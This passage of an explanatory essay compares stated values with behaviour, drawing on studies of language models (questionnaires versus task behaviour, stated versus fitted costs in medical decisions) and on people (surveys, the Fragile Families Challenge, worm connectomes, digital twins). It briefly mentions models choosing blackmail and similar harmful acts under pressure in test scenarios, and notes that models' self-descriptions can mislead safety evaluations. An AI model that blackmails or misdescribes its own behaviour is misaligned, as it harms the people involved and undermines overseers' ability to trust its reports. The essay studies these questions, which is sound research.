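Blandfort and Pawar asked their questions separately from the tests. Kocielnik and colleagues compared this with having the model answer a questionnaire and then do the task in the same conversation. They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, with two kinds of questionnaire. One applied the theory of planned behaviour, with questions about attitudes and intentions towards the specific task, and the other measured the Big Five traits.

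The models did four tasks. They decided how many cards to turn over in a game where some cards lose points. They judged a moral dilemma, read someone else's opposing opinion and judged it again. To measure honesty, the researchers had them answer factual questions, state their confidence and then review it. Finally, the models sorted words in a test of implicit bias.

The researchers ran every model about 54 times on each task, varying its instructions and the randomness of its answers. Half the questionnaires asked about one way of acting, such as playing the card game cautiously, and half asked about the opposite. The correlations measure whether a model's behaviour varied with its questionnaire answers across runs.

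Within one conversation, models' answers about the specific task correlated with their behaviour at an average of 0.40 across the first three tasks, similar to the figures for people's intentions. Including implicit bias, where the correlation was negative, lowered the average to 0.25. The Big Five traits predicted almost nothing. The best trait for each of the first three tasks had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07.

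Much of the link disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. For each task, the table uses the kind of question that predicted it best, which makes the links look somewhat stronger. The last column shows how well behaviour in one kind of run predicted behaviour in the matching run of the other kind.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in matching runs |
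|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Changing a moral judgement | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For moral judgements, models gave fairly similar questionnaire answers whether or not the behaviour test was in the same conversation, but their behaviour changed. Some models that gave way to the other opinion when the questionnaire was in the conversation tended not to when it was absent, and others did the opposite. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A safety test that kept both in one conversation could therefore give false reassurance about how a model will behave later.

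This resembles Andrews's suggestion that people try to live up to what they have said, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's answers from the effect of the questions. Several questions about independent judgement may be enough to change what a model does. Researchers could test this by leaving the questions in the conversation and replacing the model's answers with opposite ones. If the answers matter, the model's behaviour should change with them.

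Stated attitudes look most useful for predicting honesty. Across conversations, models' answers about honesty predicted their behaviour at least as well as matching behaviour did, so the answers might improve a forecast that already used past behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues did not combine the two in one forecast. They also did not ask the models about AI agents in general, so it is unclear how much of the link was specific to each model.

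The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models gave more stereotyped responses in runs where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. A forecaster could still use these stated intentions by giving them a negative weight, but they would have added little because past behaviour was an almost perfect predictor for this task.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-description and behavior across conversations, at 0.65 and 0.66. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving models one of 30 invented characters to play made their self-descriptions more varied and more stable, but no model that had lost the correlation regained it, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Giving a chatbot a cautious personality may therefore change how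 it describes itself more than how it acts.

### Stated and fitted costs in medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared what models say matters in a decision with preferences inferred from their choices. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked whether each patient had heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. A model could also say it was unable to decide, which the researchers counted as deferring.

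The best decision depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the penalty is 10 points for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If a patient has a 20 per cent chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10, or 2, for calling her healthy and 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, for calling her ill. Deferring is best because its penalty is only 0.5. If the penalty for deferring were 1, calling her ill would be best.

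As in Alice's poker game, the choice alone doesn't reveal the costs, because it also depends on the probability the model assigns to the illness. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model separately for that probability, then looked for the costs that best fitted its decisions. The inferred preferences rest on this stated belief and on the assumption that the model's decisions mostly keep expected costs low. Adding modest random errors to the probabilities changed the fitted cost ratios very little.

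The researchers also asked each model for the relative costs, both in general and for individual patients. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best choice under each set of costs.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, for each patient | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
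| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The stated costs predicted decisions worst for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Its stated general costs matched only a quarter of its decisions, while picking at random among the three options would match a third. But for Llama, the costs it stated for each patient predicted its decisions almost as well as the fitted costs did.

The comparison favours the fitted costs. Judging by their formulas, Yamin and colleagues fitted and scored these costs on the same cases, and they describe no separate test set. That probably doesn't inflate the scores much, because each fit involves only three numbers. The lack of a simple baseline is a more serious problem. Some models nearly always deferred, so a rule that always predicts deferral might match their decisions about as well as the fitted costs do. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6 per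 cent of diabetes decisions and the stated costs matched none, which could easily happen if the model almost always made the same choice.

The questions about costs also asked what the costs "should be", first for a system that supports doctors and then for a particular patient, rather than asking models to predict their own decisions. They described deferring as sending the patient for further tests. The decision prompt didn't mention further tests and only asked whether the model could decide. A model could sensibly rate further tests as expensive and still answer that it isn't sure. Better-matched questions might reduce the gap, though these results can't show by how much.

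Stated values might also be more useful to a forecaster who corrected them for exaggeration. All four models exaggerated how much worse they treated a missed disease than a false alarm. If the exaggeration were similar across diseases, the forecaster could estimate it from some diseases and correct for it in others, as researchers do when people overstate what they would pay.

### Forecasting the effect of new instructions

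Yamin and colleagues tested the fitted costs more stringently by telling the models to use a new set of costs. They used each model's original decisions to predict how much it would reduce its losses under the new costs if it followed the instruction perfectly. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31 per cent of the variance. The published significance level implies roughly 96 comparisons, but these came from only 16 combinations of model and disease, so the result is less certain than it would be with 96 independent comparisons.

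This is a real forecast, because it doesn't use the decisions made after the instruction. But it doesn't show that a model has stable preferences of its own, since it assumes that the model will replace its old costs with the ones it has been given. Part of the correlation may also have a simpler explanation, which is that models whose original decisions produced large losses by the new standard had more room to improve. They would tend to improve more even if they followed the instruction only roughly. The researchers could have tested this by comparing their forecast with one based only on the size of the original losses.

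Refitting the costs to the decisions made after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91. This suggests that much of the error came from models adopting the new costs imperfectly. A forecaster could not have used the refitted costs, because fitting them requires the decisions being forecast.

The method failed when the researchers gave models an accurate probability of illness instead of new costs. They predicted the improvement by replacing each model's stated probability with the accurate one and keeping the fitted costs the same. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with slightly smaller real ones. Seeing a probability had also changed the models' apparent preferences, making them much less willing to defer even though nobody had mentioned the cost of deferring. An inferred value that depends on whether the question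 includes a number is a poor basis for predicting behaviour in a new setting.

### Looking inside the model

A language model's developer has a complete description of the model's mechanism, which no brain researcher has for a brain. Like Dennett's Martian, the developer can work out what the model will do by running it, without mentioning its values. But the developer also has to know what situation the model will face.

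Blandfort and Pawar tested how much this matters by having another model invent situations from the same general descriptions, then running each of the tested models in them. On average, behaviour in these situations correlated with behaviour in the original tests at only 0.14. The correlation was much higher for blackmail and similar acts, at 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 when the model inventing the situations could also see the original tests. Its versions copied the emails and the office setting but rarely recreated the pressure that had led to harmful choices. Even a perfect copy of an agent is of limited use for prediction if the forecaster can't reproduce the circumstances that influence its choices.

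Researchers can also study activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Unlike a brain scan, activations give an exact record of the mechanism at work. Researchers can fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict behaviour from them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest using a probe to test whether a model contains information about its own rates of behaviour that its responses don't state, but they left that test for later work. Kocielnik and colleagues also studied only questions and responses, since outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models.

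Blandfort and Pawar suspect that the two kinds of self-prediction differ inside the model. When a model starts to respond, its activations probably contain information about that response, so training can teach the model to report it. How often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations may not be represented anywhere in it at any one moment, because that depends on how the whole network reacts to each conversation. If they are right, a probe applied while the model describes itself would find little information about this tendency, but a probe applied while it reads each test item might predict what it is about to do. Researchers could then average those predictions over many items and compare the average with the model's self-report and with other models' behaviour on the same items.

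## What it takes to gather the information

Unlike language models, people expect payment for answering questions, and some refuse to answer. Members of the American survey panel run by Pew Research Center receive an average of $11 per survey, so a values questionnaire for the charity's 1,000 donors might cost about $11,000. Data on past gifts is cheaper because the charity already has its records, though it would need each donor's permission to see gifts to anyone else. A long interview costs more than a survey. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, paid 1,052 American adults $60 each for a two-hour interview followed by surveys and experiments. An hour of brain scanning costs about $1,000, and a scan falls far short of a full physical description.

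*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that tracing one neuron and its connections cost roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so tracing all of Maria's at that price would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The method also requires a dead brain, which technicians cut into slices tens of nanometres thick, so it could not help predict Maria's giving that year.

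### Problems with asking

An experiment published by the psychologist Steven Sherman in 1980 shows that people can mispredict what they will do, and that asking them to predict it can change what they do. A caller asked residents of Bloomington, Indiana, whether they would spend three hours collecting for the American Cancer Society if someone asked them to, and 48 per cent said yes. Only 4 per cent of a second group, who had not had that call, agreed when they were actually asked to collect. Either people wanted to look generous to the caller or they sincerely overrated themselves. But when the first group received the actual request a few days later, 31 per cent agreed.

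Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Sherman's groups had fewer than 50 people each, and later reviews of many such experiments found much smaller effects on average. Still, a forecaster has to decide which behaviour to predict, because the 48 per cent was a terrible forecast of what people would do unasked but a much better one of what they did after being asked. A formula the charity builds from donors who filled in a questionnaire may therefore fail for donors who never saw one.

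Answers also depend on how questions are worded and ordered. In the General Social Survey, an American survey, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. 36 per cent said yes when this question came first, and 73 per cent did when it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters, which had presumably made people think about fairness. Both answers could be sincere, because most people care about fairness and security, and give more weight to whichever they have just been thinking about. Asking everyone the questions in the same order makes their answers comparable, but it doesn't show which order best reflects what people will have in mind when they act.

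People change their answers even when the questions keep the same wording and order. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and about one answer in five changed. On questions with a graded scale, the two sets correlated at 0.76. Noise of that size would lower a true correlation of 0.3 with giving to about 0.26. Averaging several questions, as value questionnaires do, removes some of the noise, but it doesn't help when people have really changed their minds. That becomes more likely over several years, although people's most important values tend to change least.

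People also may not know why they act. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory, as an onlooker would, rather than by observing what went on in their minds.

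This weakens the claim that values cause behaviour more than it weakens the claim that they help predict it. Even if Maria is wrong that she gives out of concern for the poor, her answer might still distinguish her from people who give less. The shoppers were also explaining a single choice that they had no reason to care about. Someone who doesn't know why she picked a pair of stockings can still know quite well that she cares more about her family than her career.

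### Gaps in the record

Maria's bank statements include her transfers to charities but not her coins in the collection basket, her Saturdays at the food bank or the appeals she threw away. To learn about these, a forecaster has to watch her or ask her, and asking brings back the problems of self-report. Park and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model with a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with consent, can accurately predict that person's later behaviour. Many people would not agree to be recorded this way, and those who would may be unusual. Tax and benefit records cover almost everyone, but legal and privacy rules prevent most researchers from using them.

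Some records don't exist because the situation hasn't come up before. If the food bank closes, the charity will have no record of what Maria does without it. The charity could look at what volunteers did after closures in other towns, if anyone kept track, or it could ask Maria what matters to her. Her answer could help more than in an ordinary year, but the charity would have little basis for deciding how much to trust it.

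### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used an unusually thorough record to test whether having fewer gaps would solve most of this. The record came from the Fragile Families study, which followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, and later the teachers and the children, at birth and at ages one, three, five and nine. They also visited the homes, tested the children and noted the state of the neighbourhood. The data covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each. Salganik and colleagues left out genetic and geographic information to protect the families' privacy.

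They invited other researchers to predict six things about each family when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (roughly, perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. Teams saw the results for half the families and predicted them for the others. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose results no team had seen.

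Altogether 160 teams submitted valid entries, many of which used machine learning. The best entries explained about 20 per cent of the variance in hardship and grades and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average for every family, that reduces the typical error by about 11 per cent for hardship and grades and by less than 3 per cent for the other four.

Salganik and colleagues also made predictions from just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. This formula was only slightly less accurate than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions resembled one another more than they resembled what happened. They all tended to be wrong about the same families, such as those that were evicted.

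The four-variable formula is close to a behavioural baseline, so thousands of further variables improved very little on predictions from past outcomes and circumstances. Some of those variables recorded parents' views, for example on marriage. But the challenge was not a test of values, because nobody measured a full set of them. Whether someone loses a job also depends at least as much on the employer as on what the person cares about, whereas giving to charity is more of a choice.

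Sara McLanahan, who led the Fragile Families study, offered two explanations, which VentureBeat reported. Either luck plays a major role in people's lives, or social scientists' theories are missing an important variable. To look for what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families in depth. They combined the interviews with a standard way of dividing up prediction error:

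average squared error = differences between families with identical records + error from not having found the best formula

Suppose two families have the same record up to the child's ninth birthday. Six years later, both fall behind on the rent, but only one has an aunt who lends them the money. Any formula based on those records must give both families the same forecast, so at least one forecast will be wrong. Asking about relatives in advance might have helped, but no question at age nine could have revealed an illness that began at 12. The second kind of error arises because the teams had only about 2,100 families to learn from when working out how nearly 13,000 variables combine. Data on more families would reduce this error.

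A values questionnaire can reduce the first kind of error only when families with the same record hold different values and those differences affect the outcome. It cannot reduce errors caused by later accidents.

### A worm with 302 neurons

In principle, a complete physical description would leave nothing out. Biologists have come closest with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. Researchers published the first map of its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, and have since mapped the brains of about ten individual worms. But they can't yet use the map to predict everything the worm does. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

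A wiring diagram of a nervous system lacks information that a forecaster would need. As *Connectomes* explains, it does not record whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly, so anyone who runs a simulation has to estimate both. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports experiments that stimulated a worm's neurons one at a time and measured the response in others. Signals did not travel as expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they aren't directly connected to. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 per cent of the connections between neurons can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. A worm can also learn within a minute, so a description of its nervous system may soon be out of date.

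A forecaster would also need to know what every neuron is doing at the start. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no large dataset covers even 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once. One of the best covers about 150 neurons in the head, recorded in some 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. Quilee Simeon and others trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. Given a worm's recent neural activity, the networks could predict about the next 20 seconds of it. Simeon's group estimated that forecasting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and these forecasts are of neural activity, not behaviour.

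Forecasts of this kind also become less accurate if small errors grow. Suppose an error in the starting measurements doubled every second. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. How quickly errors grow in a real nervous system depends on the animal and what it is doing. The forecaster must also predict what the animal will encounter, since a worm that meets food will behave differently from one that doesn't.

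An ordinary computer can run the existing simulations of the worm, so computing power is not the main obstacle there. It matters more for larger brains. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes detailed simulations in which ten minutes of activity took about six days to compute on clusters with more than 120 processors. At over 800 times slower than the activity itself, a forecast would be finished long after the event.

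A 2024 model called BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons, the worm's muscles and the fluid around it, and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm crawling towards an attractive chemical. *Mechanistic bridges* classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole animal. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that calculates a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons, including recordings not used in training. The researchers simplified the problem by using an earlier finding that a few measurements of the worm's behaviour are enough to approximate the activity of its neurons. Describing the worm's behaviour was a useful shortcut for modelling its neurons, even though the animal is so simple.

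### Two hours of conversation

A long interview is a much more realistic way to learn a great deal about a human. Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer that talked with each participant for about two hours, using a script from an existing project on American lives. It asked people to tell their life story, then asked about their work, family, health and views on society, and based follow-up questions on their answers. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five games in which they could keep, share or risk real money.

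The researchers gave different parts of this information to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study, and told it to answer as the participant would. They withheld the answers it had to predict and did not score 27 survey questions because the interview had asked nearly the same questions.

| Basis of the forecast | Survey answers correct | Error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Error on games (scale of 0 to 1) |
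|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer or average for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Predictions based on demographics, such as age, race and political party, were hardly better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and so did the answers to other survey questions, which take less time to collect. After discarding a random 80 per cent of each interview, the researchers still predicted 67.1 per cent of the answers correctly. About 24 minutes of talk therefore provided roughly three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics.

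Earlier reports of this study gave a higher number, 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. That consistency is something like a noise ceiling, so dividing by it is reasonable, but the result needs to be compared with a baseline on the same scale. Using the newer figures, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent on that scale.

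The games are the only part of the table that involves real money, and the extra information did not help predict how people played them. All the simulations were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulations also tended to play more like someone trying to maximise earnings than people do, even when they were based on two hours of interview.

### Digital twins in new studies

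Companies now sell simulations of this kind as "digital twins" of real people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people who had already spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies. These studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news article or apply for a job. Each person's twin also answered the new studies' questions.

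Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for simulations that had only demographics. The twins therefore explained about 4 per cent of the variance, up from 2 per cent. On a measure of how close each answer was to the person's own, where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748, the demographic simulations 0.746 and random answers 0.629.

The two measures can disagree because a twin may rank people correctly but miss their answers. If two similar people answer 2 and 4, a simulation that uses demographics may predict 3 for both, while a twin may predict 3 and 5. The twin's predictions are in the right order, but each is still off by one point. The better ranking could help a charity choose whom to write to, but it would be less help in estimating how much each person will give.

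Park and colleagues may have gotten better results partly because their task was easier. They predicted some answers to a broad survey from other answers to the same survey, or from an interview about much the same parts of life, while Peng and colleagues used new questions on unrelated subjects. The twins also did worse on questions where one answer was more socially desirable, because they chose that answer more often than people did.

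Later work suggests that collecting more answers would not solve the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the same kind of twins had an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that the difficulty is working out which earlier answers matter for a new question. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues had earlier got very similar results when they replaced each person's full record with a summary a tenth as long.

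### Was it information about values?

Interviews improved the simulations, but an interview contains a person's circumstances and past behaviour as well as her values. If someone says "I'm at school", it is easy to guess that she has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had a language model check, for 200 participants, whether each survey answer appeared in the interview or followed from something in it. This was true of 70 per cent of the questions about facts and behaviour, but only 24 per cent of those about social and moral attitudes. Simulations given the interview did better on topics such as work and religion, while those given survey answers did better on attitudes.

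So a good part of what the interview added was ordinary biography, but not all of it, because the interview still gave a 5-point advantage over demographics on questions whose answers it neither contained nor implied. That advantage might come from people's general outlook or from details of their lives that the check missed. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) finds that simulations do better on subjects tied to stable attributes and values than on lived experience. But that shows only that opinions linked to values are easier to predict, not that knowing someone's values is what makes the predictions accurate.

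To test whether stated values help prediction, researchers could remove from the transcripts every passage in which a participant says what matters to her, keep the facts of her life, and measure how much accuracy falls. A second version would keep the values and remove the facts. The two versions should be the same length, and the test should include choices with real consequences as well as survey answers.

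Park and colleagues suspect that the interviews failed on the money games because they capture the values people express but not how people act on them when money or reputation is at stake. They suggest also measuring how people divide money with a stranger on paper. In Hanel and colleagues' study, a similar task of dividing points barely predicted how often students said they helped others, but dividing money on paper is much more like the money games than like giving a stranger a lift.
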